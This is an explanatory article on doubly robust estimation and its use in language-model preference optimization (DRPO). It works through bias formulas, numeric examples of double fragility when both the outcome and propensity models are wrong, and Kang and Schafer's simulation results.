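# Double robustness in preference optimization when both models are slightly wrong

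## What are preference optimization and double robustness?

Preference optimization trains a language model on the choices people make between pairs of responses. It grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a program learns from human judgments because nobody can write a formula for doing the task well. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the modern form to experiments in 2017, in which people compared short clips of agents playing Atari games. Researchers applied the idea to language models from 2019, and in 2022 OpenAI named it as the training method behind ChatGPT. Preference optimization is now one of several training stages. Developers also fine-tune models on example answers and on problems whose solutions a computer can check, while the preference stage mostly shapes tone, format and other qualities that are hard to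 measure.

Double robustness comes from the statistics of incomplete data. A doubly robust estimator uses two estimated models and converges to the right answer if either is correct. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to preference optimization in an algorithm called doubly robust preference optimization, or DRPO.

### From comparisons to a trained model

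Each record in a preference dataset contains a prompt, two responses to it, and a label for the response that a person preferred. In the standard account, a language model called the reference policy, π_ref, writes both responses independently. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability, and here an action is a whole response. The labels depend on an unobserved function g*(x, y₁, y₂), the probability that a person shown prompt x prefers response y₁ to response y₂. An estimate of g*, written ĝ, is called a preference model.

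Collecting such records is laborious. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and gathered rankings on 33,000 prompts, as Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. To save time, OpenAI had contractors rank between four and nine responses at once, then split each ranking into pairs. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 comparisons. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a label is better treated as one draw from a probability distribution than as a fact about the two responses. In many current datasets the judge is another language model, but the data have the same structure.

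To learn from these labels one needs some assumption about how g* behaves. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every response a hidden score, its reward r*(x, y), and lets the preference depend only on the difference between two scores:

g*(x, y₁, y₂) = σ(r*(x, y₁) − r*(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Under the Bradley–Terry model, two responses with equal rewards are each preferred half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 is preferred about 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 2 about 88%. This is a stronger assumption than it looks, because it also limits how preferences can combine. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, then under the model they must prefer A to C about 88% of the time. The model also rules out cycles in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. Xu and colleagues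 cite empirical work in which human choices break such rules. Lambert regards the model as an approximation that often works well in practice. Both can be true, and much of the later argument depends on how useful a good approximation is.

A reward model is an estimate of r*. Developers usually build one from a language model by adding a small output layer that produces a single number for a prompt and response. They then adjust it to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which means minimizing the average of

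−log σ(r̂(x, y_w) − r̂(x, y_l)),

where y_w is the response that won the comparison and y_l the one that lost. Putting r̂ into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a preference model, so a reward model is one route to ĝ. There are others that do without hidden scores.

The next step is to find a policy π whose responses earn high reward. Pure reward-seeking goes wrong quickly, because the reward model has learned from a limited range of text and its scores mean little outside that range. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

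maximize over π: average of r̂(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they become more different. The number β sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write that the KL penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

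The reference policy generated the responses that people compared, and it also anchors the penalty. In the textbook recipe, one fine-tuned model does both. But a developer who downloads a public dataset may be training on responses from someone else's model, or from a mixture of models, and then has to estimate the distribution that produced them. Below, "reference policy" always means that distribution, and π̂_ref is an estimate of it.

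Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the classic algorithm for this maximization. The language model writes fresh responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes responses that scored better than expected more probable and the others less so. It usually takes a few steps on each batch. At each step it computes the ratio of a response's current probability to its probability when the batch was written, and it removes the incentive to push that ratio far from 1, so that no single update changes the model drastically. PPO-based training depends on the reward model, so if r̂ overrates some kind of answer, training will tend to favor that kind of answer. The reference policy enters only through the penalty, so Xu and colleagues class PPO-based methods as robust to errors in the reference policy.

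Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the penalized objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Turning this around expresses the reward through the policy: r(x, y) equals β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. Bradley–Terry uses only differences in reward between two responses to the same prompt, so that last term cancels. What remains is a formula for the probability of each label that contains only the policy and the reference policy:

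σ( β log [π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] ).

Training adjusts π to make the observed labels probable under this formula, without generating or scoring new responses. DPO and related methods are still widely used because of this simplicity, although Lambert reports that they performed slightly worse than reinforcement learning in several controlled comparisons.

DPO depends on the reference policy, which appears in both terms of the formula. When the true reference policy is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend fitting a substitute to the winning responses in the dataset to reduce the mismatch with the true policy. This probably helps, but the winning responses are a selected sample of what the original model wrote. A substitute fitted to them is therefore biased toward the kind of response people like, and a larger dataset would not remove this bias.

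PPO is therefore vulnerable to errors in the reward model, and DPO to errors in the reference policy. Both assume the Bradley–Terry model. Statisticians had long faced a similar choice between two models.

### Estimating an average when some outcomes are missing

An Indian health survey asked 49,700 sexually active men whether they had paid for sex in the past year. Among the unmarried men, 18% refused to answer, and 6.9% of those who answered said yes. Seaman and Vansteelandt (2018), in *Introduction to Double Robust Methods for Incomplete Data*, use this case to show how much refusals can affect an estimate. After analysts adjusted for 24 background variables, such as age and education, the estimate for unmarried men rose to 12.3%.

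In the general problem, a researcher knows some background facts x about everyone in a sample but sees the outcome y for only some of them, and wants to estimate the mean of y in the whole population. To do this, the researcher must assume that the data are "missing at random", meaning that among people with the same x, whether y is observed does not depend on its value. This assumption is often doubtful, as Kang and Schafer (2007) acknowledge in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, though they rely on it. Under this assumption, there are two ways to estimate the mean.

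Outcome regression models the answers. The researcher fits a function m̂(x) to the people who responded, uses it to predict an outcome for everybody, and averages the predictions:

(1/n) Σ m̂(xᵢ).

Inverse probability weighting models the responding. The propensity score e(x) is the probability that a person with background x has an observed outcome. The researcher estimates it and divides each observed outcome by it:

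(1/n) Σ tᵢ yᵢ / ê(xᵢ), where tᵢ is 1 if the outcome is observed and 0 if not.

A respondent who had a one-in-four chance of answering counts as four people, because they also represent three similar people who did not answer. Kang and Schafer note that importance sampling uses the same idea to estimate an average under one distribution from samples drawn from another.

A small example from Seaman and Vansteelandt shows how each method can fail. A population has three equal groups with average outcomes of 0, 1 and 1, so the true mean is 0.67. The chance of responding is about 98% in the first group, 50% in the second and 2% in the third. Suppose an analyst fits a straight line to the respondents, almost none of whom come from the third group. The line rises from 0 to about 1 between the first two groups and continues to roughly 1.9 for the third, where the true average is 1. The estimated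 mean settles at 0.94, and collecting more data of the same kind will not correct it.

Weighting with a correct propensity score does converge to 0.67. But each respondent from the third group gets a weight of about 56, so the estimate depends heavily on the few who happen to respond. In a version of the example where the straight line is correct, the simplest weighted estimate has more than eight times the variance of the regression estimate, even with 100,000 people in the sample. These large weights are also wrong if the propensity score is wrong.

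An estimator is consistent if it converges to the true value as the data grow. A model is misspecified if it stays wrong however much data one fits it to, as the straight line did, whereas ordinary sampling error shrinks with more data. The researcher fits m̂ and ê only to estimate the mean, so they are called auxiliary models, or "nuisance models" in statistics. Outcome regression is consistent if m̂ is correctly specified, and weighting if ê is, provided that everyone has a real chance of being observed.

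The same tools are used in causal inference, the study of the effects of treatments. If a patient takes a drug, the outcome they would have had without it is always missing. The propensity score here is the probability that a patient receives the treatment, given their background.

In the 1990s James Robins and his colleagues combined the two approaches. Their estimator starts from the regression predictions and adds a correction, a weighted average of the amounts by which those predictions miss the observed outcomes. According to Seaman and Vansteelandt, Robins and his colleagues wanted to reduce the variance of weighting. In 1999 Scharfstein and colleagues pointed out that the estimator was also consistent when the propensity model was wrong, as long as the outcome model was right. The name "double robustness" came later. Survey statisticians had devised a closely related estimator in the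 1970s, also to gain precision.

### The same problem in preference data

Suppose a developer has a candidate policy π and wants to know how often people would prefer its responses to those of the reference policy, π_ref. This probability is the total preference, p*(π). The developer cannot measure it directly from the dataset, because people compared only responses from π_ref. The comparisons between responses from π and π_ref are missing, much as the silent men's answers were.

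There are again two ways to fill the gap. The direct method draws responses from π and uses the preference model ĝ to predict how they would fare. The other method reuses the existing labels and weights each response by its importance ratio, π(y|x) / π̂_ref(y|x), so a response that π is three times as likely to write as the reference policy counts three times. Xu and colleagues liken the propensity score in causal inference to the reference policy, and outcome regression to the reward function. Their estimator of total preference uses ĝ, so here the preference model plays the role of outcome regression.

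| In the missing-data problem | In preference optimization | Its part in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity score | Reference policy | Describes how the observed data arose and supplies the weights |
| Outcome regression | Preference model | Predicts the outcomes that nobody observed |
| Population mean | Total preference | The quantity to estimate |

DRPO uses both auxiliary models and trains a policy to score well on a doubly robust estimate of total preference. Its guarantee has the same form as the one from the 1990s. The estimate is consistent if either the preference model or the reference policy is correct, and the developer doesn't need to know which.

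That is an improvement over a method that depends on a single model being right. But the guarantee allows for only one wrong model, and both may be wrong. Human choices may not follow Bradley–Terry, and the reference policy may be a guess about a mixture of systems that the developer has never seen. This caution is familiar in causal inference. Ding (2023), in *A First Course in Causal Inference*, introduces the doubly robust estimator with the remark that both models may be misspecified in practice. Kang and Schafer simulated a case in which both models looked reasonable but were somewhat wrong, and none of the doubly robust estimators they tried improved on plain outcome regression. If a developer's preference model and reference policy are both slightly wrong, is a doubly robust method still safer than relying on one model alone, or can it do worse?

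## Why is one correct model enough, and what happens when neither is correct?

It can do worse, and a short calculation, easiest in the survey problem, shows when. As before, x is the background facts, y is the outcome, t is whether a person answered (1 or 0), m̂(x) is the outcome model, and ê(x) is the estimated propensity score. The true functions are m(x), the average outcome among people with background x, and e(x), their actual chance of answering.

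### The estimator

The bias of outcome regression is the average amount by which its predictions are too high or too low. The researcher cannot see that amount for the people who refused. For the people who answered, though, the researcher can compute the residual y − m̂(x). Weighting each residual by 1/ê(x) gives an estimate of the average residual in the whole population. Adding it to the regression estimate produces the doubly robust estimator:

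(1/n) Σ [ m̂(xᵢ) + (tᵢ / ê(xᵢ)) · (yᵢ − m̂(xᵢ)) ].

In Seaman and Vansteelandt's three-group example, the straight line overshot the third group's average by about 0.9. With a correct propensity score, the few respondents from that group are weighted heavily enough that their residuals lower the prediction for the whole group, including the people who never replied, by the same amount.

*A First Course in Causal Inference* also derives the formula by starting with weighting. An analyst can subtract m̂'s prediction from each outcome, weight only the remainder, and add the predictions back. If x helps to predict y, the remainders usually vary less than the outcomes, even when m̂ is wrong, so the estimate becomes steadier.

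Testa, Chiaromonte and Roeder (2026), in *Rescuing double robustness*, rearrange the same estimator into three pieces:

regression estimate + weighted estimate − (1/n) Σ tᵢ m̂(xᵢ) / ê(xᵢ).

The last piece is a weighted average of the predictions for respondents. If m̂ is correct, this average has the same expected value as the weighted estimate, so the two cancel on average and leave the regression estimate, which is valid in this case. If ê is correct, it has the same expected value as the regression estimate, so those two cancel on average and leave a valid weighted estimate.

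### Why the bias vanishes

Suppose the researcher fitted both models on separate data, so that m̂ and ê count as fixed functions. Now compare one person's term in the estimator with that person's actual outcome:

m̂(x) + (t / ê(x)) · (y − m̂(x)) − y = (t / ê(x) − 1) · (y − m̂(x)).

The right-hand side is what this person adds to the error. Next, average it over all people who share the same x. Among them t averages e(x) and y averages m(x). The missing-at-random assumption makes t and y independent within this group, so the average of the product equals the product of the averages:

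(e(x) / ê(x) − 1) · (m(x) − m̂(x)).

Averaging over the whole population, which E[·] denotes, and flipping both signs gives the bias:

E[ (m̂(x) − m(x)) · (1 − e(x) / ê(x)) ].

The first factor is the outcome error and the second is the weight error. If the outcome model is correct, the first factor is zero for every x, so the bias is zero however bad the weights are. Likewise, if the propensity model is correct, the second factor is zero for every x, and the bias is zero however bad the predictions are. The bias is also zero if neither model is correct everywhere but at least one is correct at each x.

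Guo, Dawid and Berzuini (2015), in *Sufficient Covariate, Propensity Variable and Doubly Robust Estimation*, prove the guarantee separately for each model being correct. Their proof is shorter, but it doesn't show how large the bias is when neither model is correct. The product form also gives the size of that bias, which is why the bias is called "product bias".

Even when one model is correct, the guarantee holds only on average. For any single person t is either 0 or 1, so t/ê − 1 is not zero even if ê is exactly right. When ê is 0.02, that factor is −1 for a person who refuses and +49 for one who answers. These values balance out over a very large sample, but they may not in a sample of a few hundred, and any remaining imbalance multiplies the outcome model's residuals. Yang, Thomas and Li (2026) conclude in *Demystify Doubly-Robust Estimation* that when some propensities are close to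 0 or 1, getting the outcome model right matters more than getting the propensity model right.

One correct model also doesn't guarantee a correct margin of error. *Pulling back the curtain* (2025), a tutorial for epidemiologists, points out that its formula for the estimator's variance requires both models to be correct. With only one correct model, the estimate still converges to the right value, but the usual confidence interval may be too narrow or too wide.

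### When both models are wrong

Weighting and regression are both special cases of the doubly robust estimator, so their biases follow from the same formula. Setting m̂ to zero everywhere leaves only weighting, and dropping the correction leaves only regression.

| Method | Bias |
|---|---|
| Outcome regression | E[ m̂ − m ] |
| Inverse probability weighting | E[ (e/ê − 1) · m ] |
| Doubly robust | E[ (m̂ − m) · (1 − e/ê) ] |

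To see how these compare, take a population of two equally large groups. In group A the outcome model predicts 1 too high and the propensity score is correct. In group B the outcome model predicts 2 too low, and the true average outcome is 0.5. People in group B answer with probability 0.10, but the propensity model puts this at 0.02. (An analyst who could see the two groups would just count the answers. Group B stands for a region of x where a smooth formula fits badly.)

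Regression has a bias of (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5. Weighting is right in group A, but in group B its weights are five times too large, so it counts an average of 0.5 as 2.5, and its overall bias is +1. The doubly robust estimator has a bias of +4.

The correction causes this. In group A, it removes the entire error of +1. In group B, the prediction is 2 too low, so the correction should add 2. Because the weights are five times too large, it adds 10 and leaves the prediction 8 too high. The average bias over both groups is 4, eight times the size of the regression bias.

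If the propensity model had estimated group B's chance of answering as 0.08, the correction would have added 2.5 instead of 2. The doubly robust bias would then be +0.25, half the size of the regression bias. The next table varies only this estimate.

| Estimated propensity in group B (true value 0.10) | Regression bias | Weighting bias | Doubly robust bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.5 | +1.00 | +4.00 |
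| 0.05 | −0.5 | +0.25 | +1.00 |
| 0.08 | −0.5 | +0.06 | +0.25 |
| 0.10 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | −0.5 | −0.20 | −0.80 |

In this population, the doubly robust estimator beats regression when the estimated propensity in group B is between about 0.067 and 0.20, and does worse outside that range. An estimate of 0.02 is only eight percentage points below the true value of 0.10, but it makes the weights five times too large. When probabilities are small, a model can be only slightly wrong in absolute terms and still produce very inaccurate weights.

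Testa and colleagues call this failure "double fragility". When both models are wrong, their errors compound in the correction, and the doubly robust estimate is further from the truth than either simple estimate. *A First Course in Causal Inference* had already said the estimator may be "doubly fragile" for the same reason. In the example, the two simple estimates miss by −0.5 and +1, and the doubly robust estimate falls far outside the range between them. Testa and colleagues base their remedy, adaptive correction clipping, on that observation.

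### What decides whether the correction helps

The size of the weight error matters most. At each x, the correction multiplies the regression error by 1 − e/ê. If the estimated propensity is too high, this factor lies between 0 and 1, so the correction removes only part of the error. If the estimated propensity is too low, the correction overshoots. Once the estimate falls below half the true value, the overshoot is larger than the original error, and it can grow without limit. Underestimating a small propensity is therefore much more dangerous than overestimating it. Yang and colleagues also note that a wrong propensity model sometimes gives less extreme weights than the correct one, which can make the estimate more stable.

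It also matters whether the two kinds of error occur in the same places. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so

doubly robust bias = (average outcome error) × (average weight error) + covariance of the two errors.

If the errors are unrelated across the population, their covariance is zero and the doubly robust bias is the regression bias multiplied by the average weight error. That average is often small, because an analyst can check whether the weights t/ê average about 1 and rescale them if they do not. With a propensity estimate of 0.02, the average outcome error in the example is −0.5 and the average weight error is −2, so their product contributes +1 to the bias. The other +3 comes from the covariance, because the large outcome error and the large weight error both occur in group B.

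Real data may well show such a pattern. Where few people answer, the outcome model has little data and must extrapolate. Propensities are also small there, so a modest absolute error becomes a large relative one. Yang and colleagues call this combination "double jeopardy". Leaving the same important variable out of both models can create a similar link.

An estimator can improve every prediction and still give a worse average, because the original errors may have partly cancelled. In the example, regression's errors of +1 and −2 partly offset each other, which can't be counted on in general, and leave an overall bias of −0.5. In the last row of the table, where the estimated propensity is 0.50, the correction removes all of the error in group A and a fifth of the error in group B. Both groups are now closer to the truth, but the overall bias grows to −0.8. Had the errors been +1 and −1, regression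 would have had no bias, and any weight error confined to group B would have introduced some.

*Model misspecification and bias for inverse probability weighting and doubly robust estimators* (Waernbaum and Pazzagli, 2017) computes the biases in estimating a treatment effect, the difference between two means, for three designs in which every model is wrong. The doubly robust estimator had the smallest bias for each mean separately in all three designs. But in one design, a version of weighting had a smaller bias for the difference, which can happen when the errors in the two means offset each other.

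Waernbaum and Pazzagli also work out when the doubly robust estimator has a smaller bias than simple weighting. This happens when E[(e/ê − 1) · m̂], which uses the predictions, has the same sign as E[(e/ê − 1) · m], which uses the true means, and is less than twice as large in absolute value. When only one group has wrong weights, as in the example, the prediction for that group must lie between zero and twice the true mean. The outcome model in the example predicts −1.5 where the true mean is 0.5, which is outside this range, so weighting has the smaller bias in every row of the table where the propensity is wrong.

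The doubly robust estimator's advantage depends partly on where the outcome scale starts. If every outcome and prediction were 10 higher, its biases would stay the same, but the weighting estimator's biases would become 21 times as large. Analysts usually avoid this problem by dividing the weighted sum by the sum of the weights. Waernbaum and Pazzagli show that the bias of this normalized version depends only on how the weight errors vary together with the true outcomes. Adding a constant to every outcome therefore doesn't change its bias, which makes it harder for the doubly robust estimator to outperform.

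Double fragility is possible, but two wrong models do not always produce it. With milder errors, the doubly robust estimator can be the most accurate. In one of Waernbaum and Pazzagli's numerical examples, the true outcome curves were exponential but the analyst fitted straight lines, and the propensity model had a slightly wrong shape. The true treatment effect was 5.94. The errors were −0.16 for simple weighting, +0.05 for normalized weighting and −0.02 for the doubly robust estimator. In the simulations by Yang and colleagues in which both models were wrong, the doubly robust estimator was never the most biased of the three methods.

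This may explain why experts have described the same formula so differently. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015), a review of Robins's work, argues that both models are usually wrong, but that a doubly robust estimator's bias is "of second order", a product of two errors, and so is generally smaller than the bias of an estimator that relies on one model. *A First Course in Causal Inference* warns that multiplying two errors may produce a much larger one. Robins and three colleagues were also cautious in their *Comment* (2008) on Kang and Schafer, writing that a doubly robust estimator "can do very, very poorly when both are incorrect".

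The product of the outcome error and the weight error is smaller than the outcome error only if the weight error is below 1. A typical weight error of 0.1 cuts the outcome error to about a tenth, while a weight error of 4 quadruples it. The favorable argument is therefore sound when the ratio of estimated to true propensities is close to 1, but it offers little reassurance otherwise. Guo and colleagues add that an analyst can rarely measure how far either model is from the truth, which makes the theory hard to apply.

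The same algebra holds outside surveys. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* (2015) uses this estimator to evaluate one decision policy from data collected under another. A ratio of two probabilities replaces 1/ê, and a model of the reward replaces m̂.

### Errors that shrink and errors that stay

So far "slightly wrong" has meant a small error at one moment. It also matters a great deal whether more data would reduce that error. It would if the model is flexible but was trained on too few examples, whereas if the model is misspecified, the error would remain however much data was added.

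*Deepening the Understanding of Double Robustness Geometrically* (2024) distinguishes "model double robustness", which requires only one correct model, from "rate double robustness", which allows both models to be wrong at every sample size if their errors shrink fast enough as the data grow.

How fast is fast enough follows from an upper limit on the product bias. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

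|bias| ≤ (typical outcome error) × (typical weight error),

where "typical" means the square root of the average squared error. Random sampling noise in an average of n observations shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/2), so a hundred times more data gives a tenth of the noise. If the product of the two typical errors shrinks faster than that, which statisticians write as o(n^(−1/2)), the bias eventually becomes negligible next to the noise. Under some further technical conditions, the estimator then behaves as if the researcher had known both true models. It is efficient, meaning that its variance in large samples is as low as possible, and ordinary confidence intervals work.

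Neither model has to meet this standard alone. It is enough if both errors shrink slightly faster than n^(−1/4), or if one shrinks more slowly and the other shrinks fast enough to compensate. Regression's bias is not a product of two errors, so it generally shrinks only as fast as the error of its one model.

In the next table, both typical errors equal n^(−0.3) in the first case and stay at 0.05 in the second. The figures are for the worst case, in which no errors cancel and the doubly robust bias is as large as the inequality allows.

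| Sample size | Sampling noise | Regression bias, shrinking errors | Doubly robust bias, shrinking errors | Regression bias, fixed errors | Doubly robust bias, fixed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.063 | 0.0040 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.00025 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0040 | 0.000016 | 0.05 | 0.0025 |

When the models' errors shrink as the sample grows, the regression bias falls more slowly than the noise, going from about 6 times the noise to about 40 times. The doubly robust bias starts below the noise and falls further below it. *Causal inference under transportability assumptions for conditional relative effect measures* (2024) reports a similar experiment on carrying results from one population to another. The experiment used the true functions plus artificial errors that shrank at a chosen rate. The doubly robust estimator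 came close to its best performance once the errors shrank as fast as n^(−1/4). Regression needed a rate of about n^(−1/2), which the paper notes one would expect only from a correctly specified parametric model.

This is probably the best argument for using doubly robust methods with machine learning, where models are flexible and tend to converge slowly. But it assumes that both models converge to the truth, and do so fast enough. Robins and his colleagues doubted this for problems with many background variables. They wrote that with 20 to 100 continuous variables, nobody can hope to estimate either function without restricting its form, which brings back the risk of error that more data won't remove.

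With fixed errors, the doubly robust bias in the table stays at 0.0025 as the sample grows. That is a twentieth of the regression bias, so a doubly robust method would be the better choice here. But more data of the same kind only narrows the confidence interval around a wrong value. Above roughly 160,000 observations the bias is larger than the noise, and at 100 million it is 25 times as large. Waernbaum and Pazzagli ran simulations with between 500 and 5,000 people and also found that, when the models were misspecified, the bias did not decline with more data but settled near the limit that their formulas give.

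## What happened when statisticians tested two moderately wrong models?

The harm done by two wrong models depends on the kinds of mistakes analysts make, and Kang and Schafer built their simulation around a plausible kind. In 2005, Heejung Bang and James Robins had recommended doubly robust estimators for routine use because these estimators give an analyst two chances to be nearly right. In *Rejoinder*, a reply to their critics, Kang and Schafer (2007) write that they had fully expected their simulation to show the benefits of using two models and were surprised when it didn't.

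### The design

The simulation loosely imitates a study of dieting among teenagers. The study's researchers wanted to know what the dieters' body mass index would have been a year later if they had not dieted, so the outcome is missing for every dieter. Kang and Schafer decided in advance which features of the real data to copy, including how well the background variables predict the outcome and how the estimated propensities are spread. After much trial and error, they found one artificial population that met all their conditions.

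Each simulated person has four hidden characteristics, z₁ to z₄, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The outcome is

y = 210 + 27.4 z₁ + 13.7 z₂ + 13.7 z₃ + 13.7 z₄ + noise,

where the noise also has a standard deviation of 1. The chance that the analyst observes the outcome is

e = σ(−z₁ + 0.5 z₂ − 0.25 z₃ − 0.1 z₄),

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley–Terry model. The true mean is 210. About half the outcomes are missing, and not at random from the whole population: a high z₁ raises the outcome and lowers the chance of observing it. Respondents therefore average 200 and nonrespondents 220. An analyst who simply averaged the observed outcomes would be 10 too low, which is about a quarter of a standard deviation.

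Anyone who could see the hidden characteristics could get both models right with standard tools: a linear regression for the outcome and a logistic regression, which makes the log-odds of responding a linear function of the covariates, for the propensity. But the analyst sees only these transformed covariates:

- x₁ = exp(z₁/2)
- x₂ = z₂ / (1 + exp(z₁)) + 10
- x₃ = (z₁z₃/25 + 0.6)³
- x₄ = (z₂ + z₄ + 20)²

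After the transformation, one can in practice still recover the z's from the x's, so the missing-at-random assumption holds. But the correct models now involve terms such as x₃/log(x₁), which nobody would think to include. An analyst would naturally fit the same two regressions to the x's.

Both models are "moderately" wrong in the sense that they fit the data well and their predictions correlate strongly with those of the correct models. In a sample of 200 that Kang and Schafer examined, the wrong outcome regression explained 81% of the variance among respondents, and both wrong models passed the routine checks. The fitted values of the wrong and right outcome models had a correlation of about 0.9, as did the fitted log-odds of the wrong and right propensity models.

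Kang and Schafer drew 1,000 samples of 200 people and another 1,000 samples of 1,000 people. They applied each estimator to every sample and compared the results with 210.

### The results

They measured accuracy in two main ways. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared miss, so a handful of terrible estimates can dominate it. The median absolute error is the size of miss that half the samples exceed, and it does not depend on how bad the worst samples are. With both models wrong, the results were:

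| Method | RMSE, 200 people | RMSE, 1,000 people | Median error, 200 people | Median error, 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome regression | 3.26 | 1.72 | 2.24 | 1.15 |
| Normalized weighting | 8.35 | 12.10 | 3.32 | 2.80 |
| Standard doubly robust | 12.96 | 157.21 | 3.54 | 5.32 |

Regression did best on every measure. Its error roughly halved with five times as much data, while the RMSE of the standard doubly robust estimator grew twelvefold. Judged by RMSE, an analyst with 1,000 people would have done far better to average the observed outcomes without adjustment, which misses by only about 10.

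A few extreme samples account for the figure of 157, but the doubly robust estimator also did worse than regression in typical samples. Its median error rose from 3.54 to 5.32 with more data, and the higher figure is more than four times the median error of regression.

None of this contradicts the guarantee. When the outcome model was right and the propensity model wrong, the doubly robust estimator had an RMSE of 2.48 with 200 people and 1.49 with 1,000. When only the propensity model was right, the RMSEs were 3.28 and 1.75, about the same as the 3.26 and 1.72 from regression alone with the wrong outcome model. The correct propensity model removed almost all of regression's bias but added enough variance to offset the gain. So in this population, adding a propensity model to a wrong outcome model barely changed the RMSE when the propensity model was right, but greatly increased it when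 both models were wrong.

### Why more data made things worse

The problem starts with x₁, which is exp(z₁/2). In the true propensity model, the log-odds of responding fall by 1 whenever z₁ rises by 1, but in the wrong model they fall in proportion to x₁, which rises faster as z₁ increases. It rises by 1.1 as z₁ goes from 1 to 2, by 1.8 from 2 to 3, and by 2.9 from 3 to 4. This makes little difference for most people, but for the few with a very high z₁, the estimated propensity is close to zero when the true one is only small.

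The same curve causes errors in the outcome model. The model's predictions also rise in proportion to x₁, so they are too high for people with a very high z₁. The outcome errors and weight errors are therefore large for the same people, which makes the product bias large.

Robins and his colleagues reran the simulation for their *Comment* and traced the worst result to one respondent, whose true inverse propensity was 38.7. The wrong model estimated it at 17,068. In that sample, the regression estimate was 205.78, while the standard doubly robust estimate was −2,213.

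In a sample of 1,000 people, a weight of 17,068 adds about 17 times one respondent's residual to the estimate. The correction lowered the estimate by about 2,419, so if nearly all of that came from this respondent, the outcome model had overpredicted their outcome by roughly 140. With the correct weight, the same residual would have lowered the estimate by about 5.5. Another sample produced an estimate of −175 in the same way. Removing those two of the 1,000 samples reduces the doubly robust estimator's variance from 6,854 to 890, compared with 2.2 for regression.

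Such people are rare, and a respondent with a tiny propensity is rarer still. A sample of 200 seldom includes one, whereas a sample of 1,000 has five times as many chances. Each person counts for less in a larger sample, which would ordinarily offset this. But a larger sample also reaches further into the tail of z₁, where the wrong weights eventually grow faster than people become scarce. The weights grow like exp(c · exp(z₁/2)) for some positive c, while the normal density falls like exp(−z₁²/2).

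The average weight under the wrong model is therefore infinite in this population, and the standard doubly robust estimate does not converge as the sample grows, unlike in the designs of Waernbaum and Pazzagli.

The same weights also distort normalized weighting, but its estimate is a weighted average of observed outcomes, so it can't fall outside their range. In the rerun by Robins and his colleagues, its RMSE with 1,000 people was about 11, compared with about 204 for weighting without normalization. The standard doubly robust estimator has no such limit, so it could estimate the mean of a variable centered on 210 as −2,213.

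### Other ways to combine the same two models

Kang and Schafer also tried several doubly robust estimators that don't use the standard formula. With the same two wrong models, the results differed greatly depending on the estimator.

One alternative is to fit the outcome regression by weighted least squares, weighting each respondent by 1/ê, and then average the predictions over everyone. The weights make the fit closest for people who tend not to respond. If the regression has an intercept, the weighted residuals add up to zero, so the estimator is doubly robust without a separate correction. A respondent with a very large weight pulls the fitted surface toward their own outcome. This shrinks their residual, whereas the standard formula would multiply it by 17.

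A second alternative uses the estimated propensities only to sort people into five equal groups, and adds group membership to the outcome regression as a covariate. Estimated propensities of 1 in 20 and 1 in 17,068 can fall in the same bottom group, so the difference between them has no effect. With so few groups, this method is only approximately doubly robust. When only the propensity model was right, a bias of −0.55 remained in samples of 1,000.

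A third version, which Scharfstein and colleagues had proposed in 1999, adds the inverse propensity to the regression as a covariate. In theory, this makes the estimator doubly robust.

| Method, both models wrong | RMSE, 200 people | RMSE, 1,000 people | Median error, 200 people | Median error, 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome regression | 3.26 | 1.72 | 2.24 | 1.15 |
| Propensity categories as covariates | 3.51 | 2.10 | 2.43 | 1.56 |
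| Weighted least squares | 3.83 | 3.33 | 2.74 | 2.98 |
| Standard doubly robust | 12.96 | 157.21 | 3.54 | 5.32 |
| Inverse propensity as covariate | 130,000 | 230,000 | 7.79 | 5.75 |

The large error in the last row comes from extrapolation. In a typical sample, according to the *Comment*, the largest estimated inverse propensity was about 80 among respondents but 1,800 among nonrespondents. The regression estimated this covariate's effect from values up to 80, then extrapolated to 1,800. With a correct outcome model this estimator is consistent, but its RMSE in samples of 1,000 was 1,593, which makes it unusable even though its median error was only 0.83.

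The two better versions avoided the extreme errors, but both were still less accurate than regression. With 1,000 people, weighted least squares did worse almost entirely because of bias. Its estimates varied about as much from sample to sample as those of regression, but they were 2.99 too low on average, compared with 0.84 for regression. The version with propensity categories was 1.49 too low. All of the corrections should have raised the regression estimate by 0.84, but they tended to lower it. The wrong propensity model gave too much influence to people with a high z₁, whose outcomes the regression overpredicted. This made the regression estimate look too high overall when it was slightly too low.

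Regression did well mainly because its errors nearly cancelled, rather than because its individual predictions were accurate. Kang and Schafer plotted the errors and found that regression predicted too low in the middle of the range and too high at the extremes. Among nonrespondents, these errors left the predictions 1.68 too low on average. Since half the people were nonrespondents, the overall bias was about −0.84. The errors followed much the same pattern among respondents, and a propensity model has trouble correcting errors of that kind. Critics soon asked whether the cancellation was just luck.

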